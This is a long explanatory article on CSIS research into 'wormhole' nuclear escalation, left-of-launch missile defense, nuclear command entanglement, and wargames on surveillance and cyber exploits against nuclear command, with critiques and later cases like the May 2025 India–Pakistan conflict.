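# CSIS on wormhole escalation and left-of-launch missile defense

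## The two CSIS programs and the ideas they start from

Wormhole escalation is a sudden, unplanned jump from conflict below open war to a strategic crisis, in which a state's nuclear forces or its survival are at stake. Left-of-launch missile defense is action against a missile before its owner fires it. Two programs at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published work on these subjects in the same week of July 2020.

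Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire founded CSIS at Georgetown University in 1962, and it became independent in 1987. It is a bipartisan nonprofit with more than 275 full-time staff. General Joseph Dunford became its chief executive in 2026. Individuals, private foundations, corporations and government agencies fund it, according to CSIS's *Financial Information*.

CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues, which began in 2003, trains people early in their careers through conferences, workshops and site visits. It also does research on deterrence and escalation, risk reduction and arms control, and disarmament, according to CSIS's *Project on Nuclear Issues* page. Rebecca Hersman, who directed the project in 2020, joined CSIS in 2015 from the Defense Department, where she led policy on countering weapons of mass destruction. The Missile Defense Project has a narrower subject and focuses more on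 hardware. Recent work on CSIS's *Missile Defense Project* page includes a June 2026 report on the supply of solid rocket motors and September 2026 congressional testimony by Tom Karako, one of the project's main authors, on Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

Hersman made the wormhole argument in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020), a journal article she wrote alone. The *Texas National Security Review* published it on July 9, 2020, with a closing note that its views were her own and not those of any institution. CSIS posted a short summary on its site the next day, so a reader could easily mistake the article for a CSIS report. The CSIS report is *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2020), which was published on March 18, 2020, and drew on eight tabletop exercises. Hersman wrote it with Reja Younis, Bryce Farabaugh, Bethany Goldblum and Andrew Reddie. The project's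 partner was a nuclear policy group at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for the work, according to the CSIS page for Younis and colleagues.

The main text on the missile defense side is Green's *Offense–Defense Integration for Missile Defeat* (2020), which was paid for by general CSIS funds and had no direct sponsor. Brian Green had spent 30 years in the Pentagon, on Capitol Hill and in the aerospace industry. Breaking Defense (2020), a defense news site, covered his report on July 7, two days before Hersman's article appeared. Nothing suggests that anyone planned the two as a pair. Neither represents an institutional position, since CSIS (2025) takes no specific policy positions and attributes all views to the authors.

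### The ladder and the paradox

Hersman chose her metaphor to replace the ladder that the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn used to picture conflict in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. Reviewing the book that November, The Harvard Crimson (1965) described a climb through 44 rungs and six thresholds, from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. The rungs fall into seven groups, from "subcrisis maneuvering" at the bottom to wars against cities at the top. Nuclear weapons come into use at rung 21, according to The New York Review of Books, so 24 of the 44 rungs describe ways of fighting from that point on.

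Kahn was more careful with the ladder than many people who borrowed it. He offered it as an aid to thinking and warned against treating it as a rigid template for every crisis, as the Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) notes. He also thought the upper rungs could shape events well before any violence began, writing that they "often cast a long shadow before them" in a passage that the fan-run Baloogan Campaign Wiki reproduces. Hersman grants that many strategists have dismissed the false precision of 44 rungs, but she objects to the surviving habit of expecting crises to rise in order, one step at a time, with clear thresholds on the way.

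The ladder also gave strategists the idea of escalation dominance. In a passage quoted by War on the Rocks, Kahn defined this as a capacity that, other things being equal, gives its holder "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". Hersman describes it more broadly, as superiority at every rung. Suppose two states quarrel over a strait, and one has the better coast guard, navy and missiles. The weaker state can start a fight between patrol boats, but it gains nothing by sending warships because it would lose that fight too, so in theory it stops at patrol boats. The condition "other things being equal" matters here because a weaker state that cares far more about the strait than its rival does may escalate anyway.

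A second idea from 1965 is Glenn Snyder's stability-instability paradox, as strategists now call it. As Robert Jervis restated it in 1984, the more stable the balance is at the level of all-out nuclear war, the less stable it becomes at lower levels of violence.

For example, two imaginary countries might each have 50 nuclear missiles on submarines that the other cannot find. Country A sends armed men without insignia to seize a border district of Country B. B could threaten a nuclear strike, but both governments know that A would respond to one by firing its 50 missiles at B's cities, so A does not believe the threat. B must fight a small war for the district or give it up. A can start a small war more safely because both governments are certain that neither will start a nuclear one.

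If all of B's missiles are at a single base within reach of A's bombers, B's leaders have to consider whether the armed men crossing the border will be followed by an attack on the base, and whether to fire first. Knowing this, A has a reason to leave the district alone. If A goes ahead anyway, the crisis is dangerous from the start.

The paradox therefore depends on both sides believing that a small fight will stay small. Hersman lists several Cold War habits that supported this belief: the superpowers avoided attacking each other's central territory, worked through surrogates where they could and, especially after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, kept channels open for crisis communication. She asks whether the belief still holds in the gray zone, the region of disinformation, hacking and proxies below open military conflict, where an attacker can now reach deep inside a rival's society.

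### What keeps a conventional war from turning nuclear

In the example, the submarines gave each country a second-strike capability, meaning it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. *A Primer on Analyzing Nuclear Competitions*, a 2019 article in the same journal as Hersman's, treats this capability as a condition of being a great power, because without it the leading state could disarm its rival. A state usually acquires it by hiding its missiles or hardening the silos that hold them. Hersman adds that the state also needs enough territory for its regime to survive the first strike, and she doubts that North Korea or Israel can meet this requirement. A government without a second-strike capability faces pressure to use its weapons before it loses them.

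Two states with secure nuclear arsenals can still end up in a nuclear war if one mistakes a conventional attack for the start of a nuclear one. The traditional protection is a firebreak, a clear separation between conventional and nuclear systems or actions. For example, the early-warning radars that the United States built in Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom from 1959 did little except watch for Soviet intercontinental missiles. An enemy fighting a conventional war had nothing to gain by bombing one, and doing so would have signaled a nuclear attack.

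Entanglement is the loss of that separation. Conventional and nuclear forces, sensors or communications become so mixed that an attack on one can hit the other. Weapons are the clearest example. China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead, and the nuclear-capable aircraft of the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan also have conventional missions. Support systems have also become entangled. Hersman and colleagues report that the United States retired some of its nuclear-only communications links, and that its MILSTAR and Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites came to carry messages for both nuclear and non-nuclear operations. An enemy in a conventional war therefore has a sound military reason to attack these satellites, which it never had for attacking the radar in Greenland.

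*Under the Nuclear Shadow* applies the idea to situational awareness, the ability to see what an adversary is doing, detect attacks and tell them from false alarms. For example, a drone looking for tanks may photograph nuclear missiles, or a sensor that warns of nuclear attack may become a target because it also helps an army aim its guns. Researchers outside CSIS share the concern. In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) called a conflict between two nuclear-armed great powers unlikely but not unimaginable, and thought that new technology was increasing the nuclear danger in such a conflict.

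Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the most sensitive thing that can become entangled. It consists of the people, procedures and systems through which a government orders or prevents nuclear use. In the United States, it gives the president the means to authorize a nuclear strike and guards against accidental and unauthorized use. An attack that damaged NC3 could leave a government unable to retaliate or unable to hold its own forces back. Hersman and colleagues count every NC3 asset mentioned in the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review as dual-use, except the controls on the weapon delivery systems themselves.

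### One missile, from storage to target

On a timeline of a missile's life drawn from left to right, everything before firing is "left of launch." For example, an army might keep a ballistic missile with a conventional warhead in a tunnel and carry it on a truck before firing it at an air base 1,000 kilometers away.

While the missile sits in the tunnel, the defender can bomb the entrance or try a cyber operation, such as planting malicious code in the computers the crew uses to prepare the weapon. Once the truck leaves, the defender has to find it before striking it. American and allied forces had this problem in the 1991 Gulf War, when they hunted for Iraqi Scud launchers. Rumbaugh and Karako (2021), in a Missile Defense Project brief on sensors, link those hunts to today's left-of-launch targeting.

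At the firing point, the crew raises the missile and waits for an order and a set of coordinates. The defender now has more choices. It can hit the truck, jam the radio link that carries the order, or interfere with the sensors that located the air base. In *Missile Defense*, Mark Gunzinger and Bryan Clark of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, another Washington think tank, count lasers and electronic warfare among left-of-launch technologies.

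Once the crew fires, the defender turns to active defense, which means destroying or disabling the missile after launch, chiefly with interceptors. The rocket motor burns for a minute or two, which makes the missile easy to see, but it is hard to reach because it is still over its owner's territory. While it coasts through its high arc, an interceptor from a Navy ship with the Aegis system may hit it. As it comes down, a ground battery such as THAAD, the Army's Terminal High Altitude Area Defense, can try to intercept it. The whole flight lasts about ten minutes. If every interceptor misses, the air base depends on passive defense, which means shelters, decoys, and aircraft already moved elsewhere.

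The truck, meanwhile, is driving back for another missile. A strike on it now is too late to stop the first launch but is left of launch for the second, so in a long exchange of fire both methods are used at the same time. Together, all of these means are called missile defeat. Congress made the term official in a December 2016 law that required a "missile defeat review", which Karako, Payne and colleagues discussed in a 2017 collection of essays. Offense-defense integration, the subject of Green's report, means planning and commanding the strikes and the interceptions as one operation. When Breaking Defense described his findings, the American military had separate units, command systems and legal authorities for strikes and interceptions.

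"Left of launch" covers both physical and non-physical attacks on missiles before launch, but people often use it as if it meant hacking. An official memo helped to spread this confusion in 2014, when the heads of the US Army and Navy asked for a strategy that used "'left-of-launch' and other non-kinetic means of defense", where "kinetic" refers to physical destruction by impact or blast. The Pentagon's 2019 Missile Defense Review, which Green quotes, described attack operations to "degrade, disrupt, or destroy" missiles before launch, which plainly include bombing. The Atlantic Council's *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses* still took this broad view in March 2026, calling for kinetic and nonkinetic effects to defeat enemy systems before and after launch.

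A second confusion, between disabling a launcher and disabling a country's nuclear command, matters more for nuclear risk. An attacker can do the first without intending the second. A country whose launch truck is destroyed loses a missile and whatever the truck might have fired later, but its government can still see what is happening, talk to its forces, retaliate, or order everyone to stop. An attack on national nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) could take away all of those abilities, and leaders who noticed it under way would have good reason to expect nuclear weapons next.

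But the two can look alike to the side under attack. The targets Green discusses include command posts and targeting systems as well as launchers, and a command post that directs conventional missiles may direct nuclear ones too. If the missile on the truck were a DF-26, the defender might not know whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear, and the owner might not believe that the defender had aimed only at conventional missiles.

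Acting before launch could make a nuclear crisis safer or more dangerous. If the missile in the tunnel could be nuclear, and each government knows the other has ways of stopping it there, the defender may save a city without relying on an interceptor, but the owner may decide to fire while it still can.

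## The argument for wormhole escalation

A government that fires a missile early for fear of losing it is usually already at war. Hersman worries that a crisis could become just as dangerous before a war begins. She proposes a "new nuclear paradox" in which, as nuclear-armed states compete harder in the gray zone, the risk of a strategic crisis may rise even while the risk of conventional war between them falls.

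Glenn Snyder's older paradox depends on small contests staying small, and she doubts they still will. Suppose that instead of sending armed men into the border district, Country A spends a year building fake local news sites inside Country B and breaks into the email of B's ministers. Then, during a dispute over the district, it releases a forged recording of B's president planning to flee the capital. B's submarines can't deter this, because nobody would believe a threat to destroy A's cities over a recording. Yet if crowds fill the streets and officers start to doubt their orders, B's leaders may conclude that A is trying to bring down the state, and take measures they would otherwise reserve for an invasion.

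Hersman makes much of this argument through "what if" questions. In an October 2020 talk in Latvia, she described the wormhole as a metaphor for escalation, "or at least potential escalation". Her argument therefore depends heavily on her cases. A case supports her if a dispute moved from the gray zone toward nuclear use, or toward a threat to a state's survival, without passing through the usual stages. Many confusing and dangerous crises don't meet that test.

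### Disinformation and trust in nuclear command

Disinformation takes up more of the article than any other subject. In the simplest case, leaders act on a convincing forgery before anyone exposes it. They might also act on a story they know is partly false, because an angry public believes it. Hersman cites a 2018 NATO exercise in Lithuania, where American armored vehicles collided on a road and a doctored image suggested they had killed a local child. It seems the forgery was meant to turn Lithuanians against their allies, and it prompted no hasty decision. She also cites an MIT study that found Twitter users were 70 percent more likely to retweet falsehoods than true stories.

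Her most original point concerns NC3. Strategists have long worried about "back-door" attacks, in which hackers break into the command system to disable or disrupt it. A "front-door" attack instead manipulates the people who depend on the system. She thinks American NC3 is especially exposed to front-door attacks because its Cold War designers built it for security, speed and secrecy, and assumed that the public would trust it. For example, a rumor might spread three weeks into a crisis that a launch order had gone out by mistake and that an officer had refused it. The Pentagon could deny the story but could hardly publish the records that would disprove it.

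Hersman says relatively little about hacking of NC3, which is odd, since it is probably the most direct route from the gray zone to a nuclear crisis. An intruder can reach the nuclear forces themselves without firing anything. Hersman notes that one state's attempt to learn about conventional forces could look like an intrusion into nuclear systems. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explain the mechanism in more detail. A cyberattack could in principle cut nuclear forces off from the leaders who command them, or corrupt the information they exchange. A government that feared this might authorize field commanders in advance to launch. That would protect its ability to retaliate, but it would also let many more people decide to launch.

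The next mechanism Hersman describes is flooding leaders with contradictory reports until they cannot tell what is true. Her example is the 2018 attempt to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, and his daughter with a chemical weapon. Over the next four weeks, the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik spread 138 contradictory narratives about the attack, according to a King's College London study she cites. Britain countered them fairly well, and its allies expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats. But several EU states held back, and doubts about official accounts lingered among the British and European publics.

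Nothing in this account resembles a jump to the nuclear level. If anything, the flood of stories encouraged delay, and Hersman says that disinformation can slow or prevent retaliation. A slow response might leave a government with worse choices later, but she does not explain how this would lead to a nuclear crisis.

Her last mechanism is recruiting an adversary's citizens, who then obstruct their government when it needs their cooperation. She illustrates it with the India-Pakistan crisis of February 2019. A suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitaries in the Pulwama district of Kashmir, weeks before an Indian election. WhatsApp users spread a false story that a leader of the opposition Congress party had offered money to the bomber's family. The ruling party had 1.2 million volunteers for its social media campaign, and falsehoods about the crisis spread quickly. Facebook later removed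 hundreds of fake accounts linked to Indian parties and to Pakistan's military.

On February 26 India bombed what it said were terrorist bases at Balakot, in Pakistan. Pakistan sent aircraft to bomb Indian-administered Kashmir, shot down an Indian MiG-21 and captured the pilot. India said he had first shot down a Pakistani F-16. Two American defense officials said a count of Pakistan's F-16s had found none missing, and the Indian press rejected their account.

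This example fits the mechanism poorly, since most of the false stories Hersman describes favored India's ruling party and targeted Indian voters. It isn't much of a wormhole either, because each event fits on Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. A bombing led to an air strike, the air strike led to another, and then both sides stopped. Hersman also suspects that the confusion helped end the fighting, because each government could tell its public that it had won. She calls this "borrowed time" and fears that each new crisis will begin with more deception than the last.

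### Conventional attacks that look nuclear

Hersman's second route involves entanglement. If an enemy in a conventional war blinds satellites that also warn of nuclear attack, the state that loses them may think the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike. Hersman calls this danger "misinterpreted warning", a term taken from James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

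She adds that hypersonic missiles and long-range cruise missiles can evade the radars and satellites that the United States built to detect ballistic missiles. The United States may therefore have to rely on conventional sensors closer to the enemy for warning of a nuclear attack, and the enemy has ordinary military reasons to destroy those sensors. A small country could also mistake a Global Hawk drone that can track its mobile nuclear missiles for a sign that the United States is preparing a disarming strike.

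Hersman draws partly on the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge to explain how fear could lead to nuclear use. In a 2017 article, Talmadge argued that a conventional war with the United States could give Chinese leaders good reason to fear for their nuclear forces. They might then see limited nuclear use as their least bad response, despite China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, criticize this step and name Hersman among the writers who leave it vague. They ask why a leader who feared losing a nuclear arsenal would fire it at a country that could survive the strike and retaliate devastatingly. They consider "use it or lose it" a false dilemma because the leader could also negotiate, surrender, fight on conventionally, send submarines to sea or move missiles into tunnels. They also doubt that the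 leader would have time to launch, since a bomber flying at 1,000 kilometers per hour and first detected 100 kilometers away would arrive in about six minutes.

Kroenig and Massa also appeal to history. Soviet fighters fought nuclear-capable American bombers over Korea. In 1991 the United States wrecked Iraq's command system, and Saddam Hussein still did not use his chemical weapons. They admit that Iraq is an imperfect comparison, and that nuclear powers have never fought a large war that would test the theory.

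Kroenig and Massa's argument gives more reason to doubt deliberate nuclear use than to doubt a strategic crisis. The steps they recommend to a frightened government, such as putting bombers on alert and sending submarines to sea, could look to its enemy like preparation for a nuclear attack. If two governments did this to each other, they would be in the kind of crisis Hersman describes, even if neither wanted to fire. The six-minute calculation also covers only a single bomber, whereas a war could wear down a country's satellites and command posts over days. Kroenig and Massa accept that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly raise the risk of an accident.

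This route also doesn't fit the wormhole label, because a wormhole is supposed to start in the gray zone and here the two states are already fighting a conventional war. It may be the best developed part of her argument, but it is an older theory with a newer name. Barry Posen described the danger in his 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, long before social media or hypersonic missiles became a concern.

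### Small nuclear powers and expected rescue

The third route starts with a regional dispute. A small nuclear power may take bigger risks if it expects a great power to step in before the conflict escalates too far. An ally under the American nuclear umbrella may do the same, and Hersman calls such allies "reckless drivers," a phrase borrowed from Posen. Small states without a second-strike capability add another danger because their first move in a crisis may be their only one. Openness can also hurt small states. The United States and the Soviet Union gained stability by revealing more about their arsenals, but Israel depends on ambiguity, and a leak that exposed its forces could upset the balance it relies on.

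Hersman's example is the Kargil crisis of 1999, which began a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani forces seized positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and India fought back on the ground and from the air. As the danger grew, according to the Clinton adviser Bruce Riedel, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, "insisted" on meeting President Clinton. The United States helped Pakistan find a way out. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, later wrote that the world had come closer to nuclear confrontation than in the Cuban Missile Crisis.

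If Talbott was right, Kargil came much nearer to nuclear use than the 2018 or 2019 cases did. But it began as a conventional land grab, and disinformation and dual-use satellites play no part in Hersman's account of it. The war stayed conventional and limited even though India flew the nuclear-capable Mirage 2000 against Pakistani positions, as Kroenig and Massa point out. Sharif's appeal shows that he wanted a rescue once the operation had gone wrong. But Hersman's argument depends on Pakistan having taken the risk because it expected to be rescued, and she gives no direct evidence of that.

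Some indirect support comes from Syed Ali Zia Jaffery, who applied the wormhole idea to South Asia in an essay for CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues. He cites the political scientist Vipin Narang's finding that Pakistan once used the risk of escalation to draw in outside mediators, particularly the United States, but adds that Pakistan has since given up this posture.

### Her remedies and the fate of New START

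Hersman does not expect states to separate their nuclear and conventional systems again, so most of her remedies concern people and agreements. She wants senior officials to practice making decisions with bad information in realistic exercises, and she wants nuclear specialists to work with experts on influence operations. She argues that governments should prepare the public to resist manipulation before a crisis, much as they already ask people to report suspicious packages. She also wants talks on strategic stability to cover the information environment, and calls a discussion of norms for cyber and information warfare "long overdue".

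Hersman thinks these measures would soften a crisis, but that closing wormholes requires agreed limits. She favors the kind of flexible arms control that the scholar Heather Williams has proposed, in which one state might limit a new type of missile while the other gives up something quite different. Inspectors could make more use of satellite photographs and other public information if they can tell real evidence from forgeries. But most influence operations depend on deniability, and a state can hardly negotiate limits on what it denies doing. Hersman offers no way to verify a norm against such operations.

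She was gloomy about the existing agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was due to end in February 2021, and she wrote that its expiration "now seems nearly unavoidable". Others shared this fear, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But the two countries extended the treaty by five years on February 3, 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The extension kept each side limited to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.

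Russia suspended its implementation of New START in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States did not reply. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, five years later than Hersman had expected. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

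Her call for wider talks has had modest success. On November 19, 2026, the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps to limit arsenals or manage those risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

### Does the idea predict anything?

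Hersman names no outcome that would prove her wrong. She writes that wormholes "may appear, likely with little warning", but she does not say which conditions open one or how often to expect them, so both a quiet decade and a catastrophe would be compatible with her claim. The concept describes a possible kind of crisis and gives planners a reason to prepare for it, but they cannot use it to predict when one will happen.

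Wormhole escalation is also closer to Kahn's thinking than it looks. In a passage reproduced on the Baloogan Campaign Wiki, he thought an elevator stopping at various floors was as useful a metaphor as the ladder, and an elevator can skip floors. Other scholars have revised the ladder. In *Evaluating Escalation*, Lin-Greenberg (2023) sorts uses of force by the means a state employs, which includes drones and cyber operations in the order. This kind of framework is easier to test, because researchers can check whether leaders treat the loss of a drone as less serious than the loss of a pilot.

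Talmadge raises a deeper objection in a later paper, *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019). She examined three Cold War cases and found little sign that new technology was the main cause of escalation that leaders could otherwise have avoided. Technology was more likely an intervening variable, a means by which other causes led to escalation. This is consistent with her warning about China, where the danger arises from a war that leaders have already chosen to fight. It is harder to reconcile with Hersman's picture of states falling through a hole that technology has opened. But Hersman also blames fiercer competition and the spread of power to smaller states, so Talmadge's finding mainly weakens one part of her argument.

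States could also make wormholes on purpose. Jaffery suggests that Pakistan might draw new red lines around social unrest, an information blackout or a massive cyberattack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review implied that a cyberattack on NC3 might bring nuclear retaliation. A government that ties its nuclear threats to gray-zone events connects the two levels of conflict by policy, and a rival's hacker or propagandist could cross the line without knowing where it was. But Jaffery thinks firebreaks still separate the levels of conflict in South Asia, and that uncertainty about them may make an attacker more careful.

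The war in Ukraine gives some support to this calmer view. Russia has used hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks there, and the United States and its allies have supplied Ukraine with advanced weapons and intelligence. Trinkunas and Lin observe that new technologies have so far not led to nuclear escalation in the war, and that the stability-instability paradox may still hold. They remain pessimistic, however, and note that in the fall of 2022 American officials seriously feared that Russia would use nuclear weapons.

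A closer test came in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days after a terrorist attack that India blamed on Pakistan-based groups. In *Four Days in May* (2025), an early assessment published by the Stimson Center, Christopher Clary found that the fighting crossed earlier thresholds in its geographic reach, weapons and effects. It also produced unprecedented amounts of false information, so if disinformation opens wormholes, this conflict was a likely place for one. Yet Clary found less overt nuclear signaling than in many earlier India-Pakistan crises, and concluded that both sides worked to calibrate their escalation.

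That result goes against both halves of Hersman's paradox. Conventional fighting between two nuclear powers grew, although she had expected the risk of it to decline, and widespread falsehoods caused no visible jump to the nuclear level. One conflict cannot settle the matter, since a wormhole would be rare by its nature. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) draws on a more traditional explanation for the restraint, which is that each side trusts the other not to force a humiliating defeat or a nuclear exchange, because both fear nuclear war. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts May 2025 as the sixth militarized crisis between the two countries since their 1998 nuclear tests, and none of the six became a major war.

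Her third route fares better. American diplomacy played a large part in ending the fighting, as it had in 1999, although India insists that its disputes with Pakistan need no outside mediator. Her remark about borrowed time also looks shrewd, since India and Pakistan came out of 2019 with incompatible accounts of who had won, and their next major clash was larger. They have come out of 2025 with rival accounts again, and Pervaiz (2026) studies in *One Year After Pahalgam* how these bear on the next crisis. Clary expects the crises to keep growing more severe. If they do, the evidence so far suggests that the more likely danger is a conventional war that escalates a little further each time.

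## What exercises and wargames show

Few crises have involved two nuclear-armed states, and hacking or new sensors played a large part in even fewer, so researchers have asked people to play out invented ones. Hersman's team at CSIS ran a series of exercises in 2019 to see how officials would use new surveillance tools in a crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, led a larger series of wargames about hacking an enemy's nuclear command.

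### Spying on a nuclear-armed rival

The CSIS exercises were part of *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the two-year study with the Berkeley group. Nearly 150 people took part in eight sessions between February and October 2019, which included more than 40 hours of discussion. Participants included young nuclear scholars and policy experts with long experience in government. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Kings Bay submarine base were among the venues.

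Five sessions used a scenario set in the Taiwan Strait in 2024. Chinese and Taiwanese naval ships come dangerously close to each other, and China demands that Taiwan's navy leave the strait. American warships nearby report satellite navigation errors, and several American satellites stop sending pictures of the area. The other three used a Korean scenario in which North Korea has attacked a South Korean island, taken 50 marines hostage and pushed troops 20 kilometers past the demilitarized zone. The Taiwan scenario is closer to Hersman's later argument because it begins in the gray zone.

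In each session a technology team, playing intelligence and defense specialists, proposed ways to find out more about what the adversary was doing. A policy team, playing the senior officials who advise the president, voted on each proposal and could attach limits, or "guardrails". The technology team could argue its case but had no vote. CSIS published these counts of approvals:

| Tool | Taiwan scenario | Korean scenario |
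|---|---|---|
| Small satellites | 6 of 8 | 6 of 6 |
| Aerial drones | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Crewed stealth aircraft | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Underwater drones | 9 of 15 | 1 of 3 |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Cyber exploits | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| AI analysis software | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Small sensors placed on land | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

These numbers are only a rough guide, since the text of the study contradicts some of them. According to the text, for example, policy teams rejected every crewed aircraft in the Korean scenario. The table's totals are 45 approvals from 76 requests in the Taiwan scenario and 33 from 48 in the Korean one, so by that count the policy teams approved more requests than they rejected.

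Participants showed caution mostly through the limits they set. They required drones to stay out of the adversary's airspace, and some groups wanted a diplomatic message to accompany any launch of small satellites. In the Taiwan scenario, policy teams always approved a static net of underwater drones at a chokepoint, but approved roaming underwater drones with advanced sensors only a third of the time, even though these would have supplied more useful information.

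They also thought aircraft were riskier than vessels. The loss of an underwater drone might stay secret, but a public shootdown could force the president to respond. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, and President Trump reportedly approved strikes on Iran before calling them off. A group that met soon afterward worried that China would find drones too tempting a target, and wanted to send crewed aircraft into the disputed zone first. CSIS suspects the recent news influenced the group.

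The technology teams found much of this caution "irrational". Hersman and Stadler (2019), in *When Is More Actually Less?*, also warned that officials who refuse a tool for fear of provoking an enemy may have to "fly blind" and then miscalculate. Players were especially wary of cyber surveillance of an adversary's command systems. They struggled to say how anyone could separate spying on conventional command from spying on nuclear command, and they heavily restricted or rejected such operations.

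The researchers had not fully expected this anxiety about escalation. It counts mildly against the idea that escalation would jump suddenly, since players who faced unexplained satellite failures slowed down. But both teams played Americans, so the exercise did not show whether China would have tolerated the flights the policy teams approved, or whether the information they gave up would have prevented a mistake.

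### One drone, three pathways

Before the exercises, the researchers judged 28 technologies against eight risk factors. As CSIS defines them, a tool is intrusive if it must enter the other side's territory or networks, clandestine if its value depends on secrecy, vulnerable if an enemy can stop it working, and destructive if it damages a system while collecting information. A dual-use tool serves both conventional and nuclear missions. A predictive tool helps its owner foresee an enemy's move, a preemptive one helps disrupt that move before it is complete, and an action-enabling one opens a new military option.

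The study then describes three ways these risks could lead to escalation, which it calls provocation, entanglement and information complexity. A single drone could start all three, for example if the United States sent a Global Hawk over North Korea to look for artillery.

Provocation happens when one side sees the other's surveillance as an attack or the start of one, or when the surveillance reveals a chance to strike first. North Korea might treat the drone's flight as an act of war and shoot it down, and Washington would then have to accept the loss or retaliate. If the drone got through, it might find mobile missiles leaving their base, and American commanders might want to destroy them while they could.

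The drone could also cause escalation through entanglement. North Korea can't tell whether the drone is looking for artillery or nuclear missiles, so it might prepare to use the nuclear missiles early.

Information complexity affects the side that owns the drone. The drone's video reaches analysts who already have satellite pictures, intercepted messages and software that flags possible launchers. If these sources disagree, officials may delay a decision too long or fall back on what they already believed. CSIS describes skeptics who dismiss a warning from AI because they can't see how the software reached it, and "true believers" who accept the warning although they can't check it independently.

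CSIS rejects "disentanglement" as the main way of reducing risk. Disentanglement would separate nuclear and conventional systems again, so that an enemy could tell what the drone was for. But the same sensors now fit on many platforms and serve both kinds of mission. The United States could hardly fight a conventional war without them, and may need them to detect hypersonic missiles. The old separation was never complete either, since the United States has never had communications satellites that served only nuclear operations.

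This verdict seems right about surveillance, though it rests on the study's research into technology, since the exercises gave players no separated system to compare. The verdict also leaves room for separating a few especially sensitive systems. Like Hersman's later article, the study mostly recommends training, joint planning and talks, including talks with potential adversaries about which kinds of surveillance look threatening.

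### Hacking nuclear command

The CSIS exercises were too varied to show what caused players' choices. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a design closer to an experiment. Over two years, 580 people in 115 teams played the same game in places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience, and 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise.

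Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country with a nuclear-armed neighbor of equal strength. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirs up an uprising in a border region, declares that it now rules the region and threatens to defend its claim by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbor invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

The designers varied only the cyber threat to NC3. Some teams had an exploit, a way into the neighbor's NC3 that could block a nuclear launch. Others learned that their own NC3 was vulnerable because the neighbor had such an exploit. A third group faced both conditions and a fourth faced neither. In the briefings, the designers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words: an attack would probably work, but nobody knew for how long.

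If fear of losing control drives leaders to strike early, the vulnerable teams should have been the most dangerous. They were not:

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second. The 115 teams were split into four groups, so 21 percent is only about six teams, and the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

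Players' explanations fit the pattern. Among players who had only a vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. A government that isn't sure its missiles will launch has good reason to avoid nuclear war. This is evidence against the "use it or lose it" reasoning that Kroenig and Massa also criticized.

The exploit had the opposite effect. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams with only an exploit attacked the neighbor's NC3, as did 92 percent of the teams that also had a vulnerability. Roughly 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. Many players considered a cyberattack less escalatory than other options because it was covert.

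It also encouraged them to go further. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign, meaning an attempt to disable the neighbor's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use the exploit alone, 19 planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned to go without it. If an exploit might stop working at any time, its owner has a reason to use it quickly and to attack the missiles while they can't launch.

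Vulnerability created a slower danger because some teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating a launch or letting lower-level commanders order one. One team in the first scenario told those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. In the same scenario, 45 percent of the exploit-only teams attacked the other side's NC3. If one of them had faced the team that gave that order, a cyber operation in a border dispute could have started a nuclear war.

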